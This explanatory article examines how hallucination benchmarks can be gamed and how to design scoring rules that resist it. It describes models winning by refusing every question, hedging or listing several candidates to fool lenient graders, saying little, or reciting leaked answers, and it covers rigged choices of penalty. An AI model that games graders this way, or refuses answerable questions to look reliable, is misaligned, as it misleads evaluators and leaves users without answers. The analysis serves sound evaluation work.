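# Gaming of hallucination benchmarks: how a model can score well by refusing everything or by fitting the grader, and how to prevent it

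## What hallucination benchmarks measure, and how a model without knowledge can win

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the source the model is working from. A hallucination benchmark is a set of test questions, or of documents to summarise, with a scoring rule that turns a model's responses into a figure for how often it hallucinates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) points out that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores throughout a model's development, so a flaw in the scoring can shape how the model habitually responds.

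*AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. On a September 2026 copy of the benchmark's page, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, and the next two models had rates of 12% and 13%. MiniCPM5-1B has only one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Grok 4, which had the best accuracy when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, has three trillion, according to Elon Musk. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

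A user of Hugging Face, the website that distributes MiniCPM5-1B, asked whether the model's near-zero hallucination rate was a mistake. Someone apparently from OpenBMB, the Chinese group behind the model, replied that it was not necessarily a mistake, because a small model can reach a high "non-hallucination" rate by frequently refusing to answer. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so each refusal increases the denominator but not the numerator.

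### Three outcomes and a grader

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and another named an investment fund. All three gave wrong answers rather than answering that they didn't know. One correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain.

Benchmarks of short factual questions sort each response as correct, wrong or abstained. A model abstains when it declines to answer for lack of knowledge, whether it replies "I don't know" or asks for more context. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is meant to use these outcomes to measure how well a model recalls facts and how well it abstains when it doesn't know them. It also has a category for partial answers. Kalai and colleagues call their own three-way split deliberately simple, since a reply that begins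 "I would guess" doesn't fit well into any of the three categories.

Marking free-text responses by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use a grader, a program that compares each response with a reference answer and assigns the outcome. The grader is usually another language model. Kalai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade responses to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

Some papers use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, applies it to any refusal to answer, including refusals that protect someone's safety or privacy. A hallucination benchmark has to separate those refusals from ones that reflect a lack of knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison is following a rule about harm, and its refusal doesn't show how much chemistry it knows. If questions on medicine or law trigger many such refusals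 and the grader counts them as abstentions, the model gets credit for recognizing the limits of its knowledge, which it may not be able to do.

### Five ways to score without knowing anything

A trivial policy is a fixed way of responding that needs no knowledge of the subject. The simplest is to refuse every question, which gives a perfect result on any score that counts only false statements. By Artificial Analysis's definition, for example, a model that did this would have a hallucination rate of zero, one point lower than MiniCPM5-1B's.

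Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, rewards guessing because it gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and got only 20.8% wrong. When GPT-5-mini was told to make its best guess every time, it came out slightly ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from its readiness to guess. The incentive to guess is common. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

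A model can exploit the grader by hedging. Wen and colleagues give the example of a reply that says "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be" and then names something. A lenient grader may mark this as correct if the guess is right and as an abstention if it is wrong, so guessing can raise the model's score but not lower it. Listing several candidates ("1912, 1913 or possibly 1914") works similarly if the grader only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the text.

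A model can score well by saying very little if a benchmark checks whether the claims in a response are true but not how many there are. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

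The last policy is to repeat leaked answers. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, they can get into a model's training data, and the model can then recite them. No scoring rule helps, because the recited answers are correct. The defence has to come from the choice of questions, which is why Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, keeps a private set in reserve.

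### Uninformative results and rigged results

An impressive score is uninformative if a model without knowledge could have achieved it, or if every serious system achieves it. For example, a hallucination rate near zero is uninformative unless we also know how many questions the model tried to answer. A correct answer is also uninformative if all the leading models get the question right, and Artificial Analysis removed such questions from version 1.1 of its benchmark.

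A benchmark result is rigged if someone chose or adjusted the questions, the penalty for errors, the grader or the model version to produce it. Suppose a team tries several penalties and keeps the one that makes its own model look sensible. The scores may all be accurate, but an outsider learns little from the ranking because a different penalty would have changed it.

Neither fault requires bad intent. What appears to be OpenBMB's reply on Hugging Face also says that the group chose not to advertise the low hallucination rate because it does not show that the model knows much.

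TruthfulQA's questions are mildly fitted against one model. Lin and colleagues wrote questions, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This filter produced 437 of the 817 questions; they wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. The filter necessarily lowers that model's score. Over all the questions, its average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.209, below the 0.236 of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. On the unfiltered questions alone, the larger model does better, scoring 0.284 against 0.258. Readers can see this reversal only because Lin and colleagues described the filter and published both sets of scores. The paper's main finding, that larger models tended to be less truthful, does not depend on this pair, because the largest GPT-Neo/J model also did worse on the unfiltered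 questions than smaller models in the same family, which was not used for filtering.

### Early guards

The problem is older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* analysed pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Rejecting more inputs lowers the error rate but leaves more of them unidentified. Chow showed that the best trade-off is to reject whenever the system's confidence in its best guess falls below a cut-off, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. An error rate therefore means little without the reject rate. Kalai and colleagues cite Chow for penalising errors, which they call the classic approach to discouraging guesses.

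Examiners have long deducted marks from students for wrong answers too. On a multiple-choice question with five options, deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer makes the expected gain from a blind guess zero, because the student has a one in five chance of gaining a mark and a four in five chance of losing a quarter. A student who leaves every answer blank avoids the deduction but still fails, because a blank paper scores below the pass mark. A hallucination rate published on its own has no equivalent of a pass mark, so it does not penalize a model that refuses every question.

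Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. They note that a model replying "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful. It would score higher than the human participant in their study, whose answers were truthful 94% of the time. So they also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises, and reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. They loosely compare truthfulness to precision, the share of what a system returns that is right, and informativeness to recall, the share of what it should have returned that it did return.

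Some of their results are below, in percent. The last row follows from the definitions; nobody needed to run a model for it.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, default prompt | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| "No comment" to every question | 100 | 0 | 0 |

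On truth alone, UnifiedQA ties with the best GPT-3 run although it is almost three thousand times smaller. They differ in the combined column, which counts only answers that are both true and informative. The "helpful" prompt, which encourages GPT-3 to be truthful, nearly triples its share of true answers but raises the combined share by only 3.2 points. Most of the improvement comes from true but uninformative answers, which rise from 2.2% of responses to 36.7% (both figures by subtraction). The paper's abstract still leads with the scores for truth alone, 58% for the best model and 94% for the human, although a model that declined to answer every question would beat both.

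### Running the trivial policies first

Anyone building a hallucination benchmark can find most of these weaknesses with little effort by running every trivial policy through the full scoring pipeline before testing any model. Each policy is a few lines of code that stand in for the model. The policies' results should be published beside the models' scores.

| Policy | What the stand-in returns | What a high score points to |
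|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | "I don't know" to every question | The score ignores unanswered questions |
| Always guess | A random option, or a common answer of the right type | Guesses are free, or the questions are too predictable |
| Hedge or list | Five candidates, or a refusal followed by a guess | The grader is too lenient |
| Say very little | One safe sentence, or the question restated | The score gives no weight to content |
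| Repeat leaked answers | The reference answers, word for word | Nothing by itself: this one should score full marks |

Scores calculated from a benchmark's rules can differ from the scores its grader gives. The rules may give an abstention zero points, but the grader may mark "I don't know" as wrong or a list of five names as correct. Finding these errors requires running such answers through the actual pipeline, with the same prompts and the same program for extracting answers.

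Unlike the other policies, the answer key should score 100%, and any shortfall shows how many correct answers the grader has rejected. For example, Lin and colleagues trained a model to replace their human judges, and it marked as false a participant's statement that the ugly duckling in Andersen's tale grows up to become a beautiful swan. Finding out whether a real model has memorised the key requires different tests.

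Publishing the results matters as much as running the policies, because readers need the comparison to interpret a score. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues compared the models with random guessing and found that none did significantly better. Readers could not have learned this from the raw percentages alone.

A benchmark can be sound even when a trivial policy beats real models on it. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with prompts that spelled out the scoring. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine times the reward for a correct one, all four models had negative scores, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them by scoring zero. This result is fair, because the models answered far too often given the penalty, and nobody would mistake a score of zero for knowledge.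 The scoring rule is flawed when a trivial policy gets a score that readers would take as a sign of knowledge, as always refusing does when a benchmark reports only the hallucination rate. Such a rule has to change before anyone tests a model with it.

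## Choosing a scoring rule

Every scoring rule for short factual questions starts from the same counts. On a benchmark of N questions, a model answers C correctly and W wrongly and leaves U unanswered, so it attempts A = C + W. The rules differ only in how they combine these counts into one number, but that difference can change which of two models scores higher.

This section again uses the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. For o4-mini, the shares were 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6%. The prompts did not mention scoring. The table below gives the scores calculated from these shares under seven scoring rules. A guess is "worthwhile" if its expected score is higher than the score for abstaining.

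| Rule | Formula | A guess pays if its chance of being right exceeds | Score for refusing everything | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | 0 | 0%, the worst possible | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Precision | C/A | the model's precision so far | undefined (0/0) | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Wrong answers over all questions (lower is better) | W/N | no chance is high enough | 0%, the best possible | 20.8% | 76.8% |
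| Conditional hallucination rate (lower is better) | W/(W + U) | no chance is high enough | 0%, the best possible | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2C/(N + A) | F/2 | 0, the worst possible | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Net score | (C − W)/N | 50% | 0 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Correct minus L times wrong | (C − L·W)/N | L/(1 + L) | 0 | depends on L | depends on L |

Of the first six rules, only accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. In the last row, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, so L = 0 gives accuracy and L = 1 gives the net score. Net scores here are in points out of 100.

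### Accuracy never rewards an abstention

When a benchmark is scored by accuracy, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some response always has a probability above zero, provided that the grader would accept at least one response and the number of plausible responses is finite. The probabilities a model assigns to the individual responses being right must add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice. The proof makes no assumption about how a model finds its answers, so it also covers models that search the web when the search is inconclusive.

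The gain from a single guess can be tiny. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over thousands of questions, the gains add up. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini always to guess, its accuracy, which counts only correct answers, rose by 5.8 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9 points. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was correct, though this estimate is rough because the new prompt may also have changed some answers that the model would have given anyway.

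Most well-known benchmarks use accuracy or something equivalent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Nature article, reviews ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and lists how each is scored. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR count correct multiple-choice answers, and BBH combines multiple choice with exact matching. Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH check whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, and Humanity's Last Exam does this for the questions that aren't multiple choice. SWE-bench runs tests on code, and IFEval checks whether a text follows the instructions given. None of these nine gives any credit for "I don't know".

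The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. According to its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore earn less than an answer containing an invented fact.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards for their influence. HELM, which supplied five of the ten, contains hundreds of other tests, and some of those accept "I don't know". One, a test of social bias, describes two people fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, which the text doesn't say. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no reward for abstaining.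 On the first two, which are multiple choice, even a random pick has a positive expected score. On the other two, which test programming and arithmetic, a model needs some idea of the answer to gain from guessing.

The choice of rule also affects whether developers adopt a fix for hallucinations, because a fix can raise a model's net score while lowering its accuracy, and a team that judged it by accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. With no mention of scoring in the prompt, this check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its net score from 43 to 52. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its net score rose from 2 to 21. The check also lowered accuracy and raised net scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

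### Error rates never reward an answer

The share of wrong answers among all questions, W/N, has the opposite fault. A wrong answer raises it and a right answer leaves it unchanged, so answering can never score better than refusing.

*AA-Omniscience* reports the conditional hallucination rate, W/(W + U), to show how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. That is useful to know, but the rate is a bad way to rank models because a model can score worse by getting more questions right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns ten of the facts it had abstained on, it gets 60 right and still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10/40, or 25%.

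The rate also rises whenever a correct answer replaces an abstention, because the denominator shrinks by one and the numerator stays the same, unless the model has made no errors. A model tuned purely for a low rate would decline even questions it was certain to get right. A developer who improved a model's knowledge without adding errors would have to report a higher hallucination rate.

One more answer raises precision, C/A, on average only if its chance of being right is higher than the precision so far, which is 43.5% for GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini dropped every answer it was less than 43.5% sure of, its precision would rise, and so would the threshold for the remaining answers. Repeating this would leave only the answers it was surest of. A model that answers one of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly and declines the rest has a precision of 100%. If it declines that one as well, its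 precision is 0/0, so whoever writes the evaluation code has to choose a value to report, and choosing 100% would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

### SimpleQA and its F-score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of questions meant to be hard to answer but easy to grade. Annotators had to write questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time and was available by the end of 2023. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so the question has to ask for the city or the company. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting sources came from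 at least two different websites.

To make the questions hard, annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it wrong. Most of these models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, so that some questions would be easier and the benchmark could be used to distinguish between smaller models. The filter might have selected questions that were hard only for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues also tested four Claude models from Anthropic. The best of them got 28.9% right, against 42.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, so the questions were hard for Claude as well.

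SimpleQA's filter removes questions that all four models got right, which lowers C and raises W for any similar model. A negative net score on SimpleQA therefore doesn't mean that a model is wrong more often than right in ordinary use.

For a headline number, Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of accuracy, C/N, and precision, C/A. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so

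F = 2 / (N/C + A/C) = 2C / (N + A).

A model that answers everything has A = N, and its F equals its accuracy. One that refuses everything has C = 0 and gets an F of 0, the lowest possible. (Strictly, the harmonic mean is undefined when C = 0, but 2C/(N + A) isn't.)

Suppose the model guesses on a question it would otherwise leave blank, with probability p of being right. The guess adds 1 to A whether it is right or wrong, and adds p to C on average, so the expected score becomes 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1). This is higher than the original score, F = 2C/(N + A), exactly when p is greater than F/2.

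GPT-5-mini has an F of 0.234, so a guess raises its F on average if the guess has more than an 11.7% chance of being right. For o4-mini the threshold is 10.4%. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its extra answers were right about 9% of the time, which is below its threshold, and its F fell to 0.220. Adding only the guesses above the threshold would have raised its F, even if most of them were wrong.

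For weaker models, a guess can raise F with a lower chance of being correct. In Wei and colleagues' results, o1-preview had the highest F, 44.8%, so a guess needed more than a 22.4% chance of being correct to raise it. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest F, 8.2%, so a guess needed more than a 4.1% chance. For a model with no correct answers, the threshold is zero, so F encourages wild guesses most in the weakest models.

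Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the same result for classifiers, programs that decide whether a label applies to an item. A classifier with accurate probabilities gets the best possible F by applying the label whenever its probability is at least half that F. Since F can't exceed 1, this threshold never exceeds 50%. A classifier that can't tell the items apart does best by applying the label to all of them.

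Lipton and colleagues also noticed that the right decision about one item depends on the rest of the batch. A classifier should label an item with a probability of 10% if that is the highest probability in the batch, but not if there are many other items with a probability of 50% each, because the threshold is then about a third. Similarly, on a benchmark that uses F, the same guess at the same question can help or hurt a model depending on how well it does on the other questions, which seems irrelevant to someone who needs the answer.

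Wei and colleagues credit Kalai with pointing out the weakness, and they show that guessing always raises the expected F-score when the guess has at least an even chance of being right. This understates the problem, because the threshold is that high only for a model with a perfect score and is lower for every other model. To close the loophole, they suggest a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, although they admit that its size would be somewhat arbitrary.

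The F-score is still in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) kept it as the headline metric for a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro led at the time with 55.6. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a newer model, uses F on the same questions and defends it because it penalises abstention, but not severely. That is a fair point, and F does give the bottom score to a model that refuses everything.

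But very different models can have the same F. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F of 30%, and that a model that gets only 19% right can also reach 30% if 80% of its attempts are correct. The first model is wrong on 70% of the questions and the second on fewer than 5%. Their net scores, calculated from these figures, would be −40 and about +14.

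### Putting a price on errors

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with a chance p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when p is above L/(1 + L), a threshold usually written t. A penalty of 1, as in the net score, gives a threshold of 50%. Penalties of 3 and 9 give 75% and 90%. (The preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly lists a penalty of 2, instead of 3, for the 75% threshold.) Unlike the threshold under F, t is the same for every model and doesn't depend on the other questions.

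The same rule appears on several scales. In their experiment with four models, Kalai and colleagues told the models that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and a wrong answer nothing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and nothing for an abstention. At any given t, these scales rank models in the same order. But refusing everything scores t on the scale that rewards abstentions and 0 on the others, so readers need to know which scale was used. With t = 0.75, for example, a model that scores 0.6 on the abstention-reward scale does worse than one that refuses every question.

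L should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does, which depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

Even a very small L changes the ranking of the two OpenAI models. o4-mini has 4.6 points more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, but 56.0 points more wrong ones. It is therefore the better model only for someone who would accept about twelve extra errors to get one extra correct answer, and GPT-5-mini ranks higher once L exceeds 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08.

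OpenAI's post gives somewhat different SimpleQA figures from an earlier evaluation, with 22% correct and 26% wrong for the GPT-5 model and 24% correct and 75% wrong for o4-mini. These shouldn't be mixed with the Nature figures, but they lead to the same conclusion, with a crossover at about 0.04.

A fixed penalty can also produce a ranking that looks odd. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong. Haiku has the higher net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong), at −14.5 against −22.6, although GPT-4o gave more than seven times as many correct answers. This ranking is justified if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but it will mislead a reader who takes the net score as a measure of knowledge.

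### The break-even penalty

Suppose the score is C − L·W, where C is the number of correct answers, W is the number of wrong answers, and L is the penalty for each wrong answer. A program that refuses everything scores zero, so it beats a model whenever L is greater than C/W. This break-even penalty is 0.77 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for o4-mini, so both score lower than the program on the net score, where L is 1.

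A penalty of C/W corresponds to a threshold of C/(C + W), which is the model's precision. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a formula for a model's lead over refusing everything. On the scale where an abstention earns the threshold t, this lead is the model's attempt rate multiplied by its precision minus t, or attempt rate × (precision − t). A model whose precision is below the threshold therefore scores worse the more questions it attempts at that precision.

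The eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 all had break-even penalties below 1, and the highest was o1-preview's, at 0.89. The four models that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026 all exceeded 1 when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Gemini 3 Pro, with 71% right and about 28% wrong, broke even at roughly 2.5, and the other three broke even between 1.0 and 1.25. These are estimates from rounded scores. Newer models can thus earn a positive net score on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1.

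Moon points out that a negative score could come from a lack of knowledge or from poor decisions about when to answer, so the score alone doesn't show what has gone wrong. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models with a threshold of 75% stated in the prompt, and all twelve scored below zero. The OLMo 3 versions abstained on between 48% and 70% of the questions, while the Tulu 3 versions abstained on only 5% or 6%. When instructed never to abstain, the twelve versions answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly.

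### Fixing the penalty before seeing the results

Anyone who sets the penalty L after seeing the results can often choose the winner. For example, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by 16.8 points to 15.0 at L = 0.05, but loses by 12.9 to 13.9 at L = 0.1. A developer could publish either comparison alone without stating anything false. Publishing the penalty and the reason for it before anyone runs a model guards against this.

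*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) shows how the choice of penalty can change a ranking. It compares three commercial systems that look up documents before answering, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, a conflict of interest that they disclose. The main results use a penalty of 4, but the paper also gives scores at 1, 2 and 9. OpenAI's system comes first at every penalty. Google's comes second at 1, 2 and 4, but at 9 it scores 0.588 and falls behind CustomGPT.ai's, which scores 0.645. If the paper had given only the scores at 9, readers would have seen the authors' own product in second place without knowing that it came third at the lower penalties.

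The swap also depends on which answers count as wrong. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the document collection didn't contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues marked any answer to these as wrong, even if it was true, because they reasoned that a system meant to rely on a company's documents shouldn't answer from memory. Over three runs, Google's system gave 33 true answers to these questions and CustomGPT.ai's gave 6. If those had counted as correct, Google's system would have stayed in second place even at a penalty of 9, with about 0.70 against 0.67 (calculated from their published counts). Their rule is defensible for products of this kind, but it affects the ranking as much as the penalty does, so a benchmark's designers need to decide on both the rule and the penalty before testing.

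### What to publish

A benchmark report should first give the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered. Readers can use these three numbers to calculate every score in the table at the start of this section, including scores with a penalty the designers didn't consider. They can't recover the shares from a single score, as the two very different models with an F of 30% show. Kalai and colleagues remark that accuracy is often the headline figure for SimpleQA even though its creators intended otherwise. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the remaining questions were answered wrongly and how many were left unanswered.

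After the shares should come the score at several penalties, chosen in advance. One penalty isn't enough, for a reason that also applies in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that a fixed penalty represents only one trade-off between answering more questions and being right more often. Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For the two OpenAI models, with the same answers scored four times, these would give the following (arithmetic, in points out of 100):

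| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 | −171.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 | −670.6 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns should stay separate, because the last one would dominate an average. If a benchmark needs a single figure, its designers can first rescale the scores so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t, which keeps the scores within 100 points of zero. The scores in the last column then become −17.1 and −67.1. Averaging still gives each penalty a weight, so the designers should also fix the list of penalties beforehand.

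Because the prompts didn't state a penalty, the models couldn't adjust their answers to it, and each model's one set of answers is scored in all four columns. Kalai and colleagues point out that under these conditions no single model will be best in general unless it is always right. A cautious model does well when errors carry a heavy penalty but loses points when they carry none.

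## Telling the model the penalty, or asking for its confidence

If a prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has to guess it. A low score could then mean that the model couldn't tell which of its answers were shaky, or that it guessed because nothing in the question discouraged guessing. SimpleQA has this problem. Wei and colleagues write that an ideal model would get as many questions right as possible and not attempt those where it isn't confident. But the questions don't include this instruction, and "confident" could mean 51% or 95%.

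The evaluator can avoid this problem by telling the model the penalty before it answers, or by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right and applying a penalty afterwards.

### Writing the rule into the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions will count, and "closed rubric" if not. Adding a sentence turns any question into an open-rubric one. For the net score, they suggest telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. For plain accuracy, the added text is "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)". The version in their 2025 preprint, which works for any threshold t, begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points for a mistake, a correct answer and "I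 don't know".

The added text can offer the abstention reward t from the previous section instead of a penalty for errors, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t), which equals −L, for an error. With t = 0.75, a 75% credit for abstaining therefore creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues used the reward wording in their experiment because the decision is easier to see when the credit for abstaining equals the confidence needed to answer. A small trial of the penalty wording suggested that it would have given similar results.

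### The experiment with four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the questions first with no scoring rule stated, then again with the rule stated for each penalty L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The answers given without a rule could be rescored at each penalty.

They also ran every condition with the consistency check from the previous section as a mitigation, in which a program returns "I don't know" if the model judges that its two answers disagree. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

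The aim was to find out which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt the mitigation. The models ran on default settings without tuning, and the comparison was not meant to rank them. One model's version is unclear because the article lists GPT-5, while the instructions for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2.

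The table gives the mean score per question. At L = 0 this is the accuracy, and at L = 1 it is the net score on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | Hidden rule, L = 0 | Hidden rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with mitigation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, with mitigation | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
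| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4, with mitigation | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with mitigation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The mitigation lowered accuracy under the hidden rule, but under stated rules it helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the gains at zero are only one or two points and come from choosing between two answers, a different procedure from the one that lowered accuracy under the hidden rule. But a developer can switch procedures to suit the penalty only if the penalty is known, which is the advantage Kalai and colleagues claim for open rubrics.

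Stating the rule also changed the scores of the unmitigated models. On the same questions, Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Much of what looked like poor self-knowledge under the hidden rule was therefore the models guessing the rule wrong. Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead of the other three models, but their order reversed, from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 to Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5.

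Telling the models the rule didn't cure their overconfidence, however. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four unmitigated models still scored below zero, which is what a program that always abstains would score. This means that fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they still didn't abstain enough. If the penalty had been hidden, a developer could have blamed the negative scores on the prompt for not stating it.

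GPT-5-mini adjusted much more. When the prompt stated a penalty of zero, its share of unanswered questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, so its earlier caution was not fixed. It also overtook o4-mini in accuracy, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

### Several penalties expose a fixed policy

A single test can't distinguish a model that weighs the stakes from one that always refuses the same questions. In an invented benchmark of 100 questions, a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60% chance on each of 30 and a 10% chance on each of the other 30. The table gives the expected total scores of four policies when the prompt states the penalty.

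| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to the stated penalty | 59 | 42 | 32 | 20 |
| Always answers only the 40 surest questions | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Always answers everything | 59 | 18 | −64 | −310 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 3 and L = 9 the cautious policy scores as well as the one that adjusts, because both answer the same 40 questions. At lower penalties it scores worse, because it skips guesses that are worth making. The policy of answering everything ties with the best policy at L = 0 but scores worse at every higher penalty. Only the policy that adjusts does best in all four columns. Kalai and colleagues likewise point out in their preprint that a single model can be the best at every threshold once the prompt states the threshold. They call this ability to adjust behavioural calibration.

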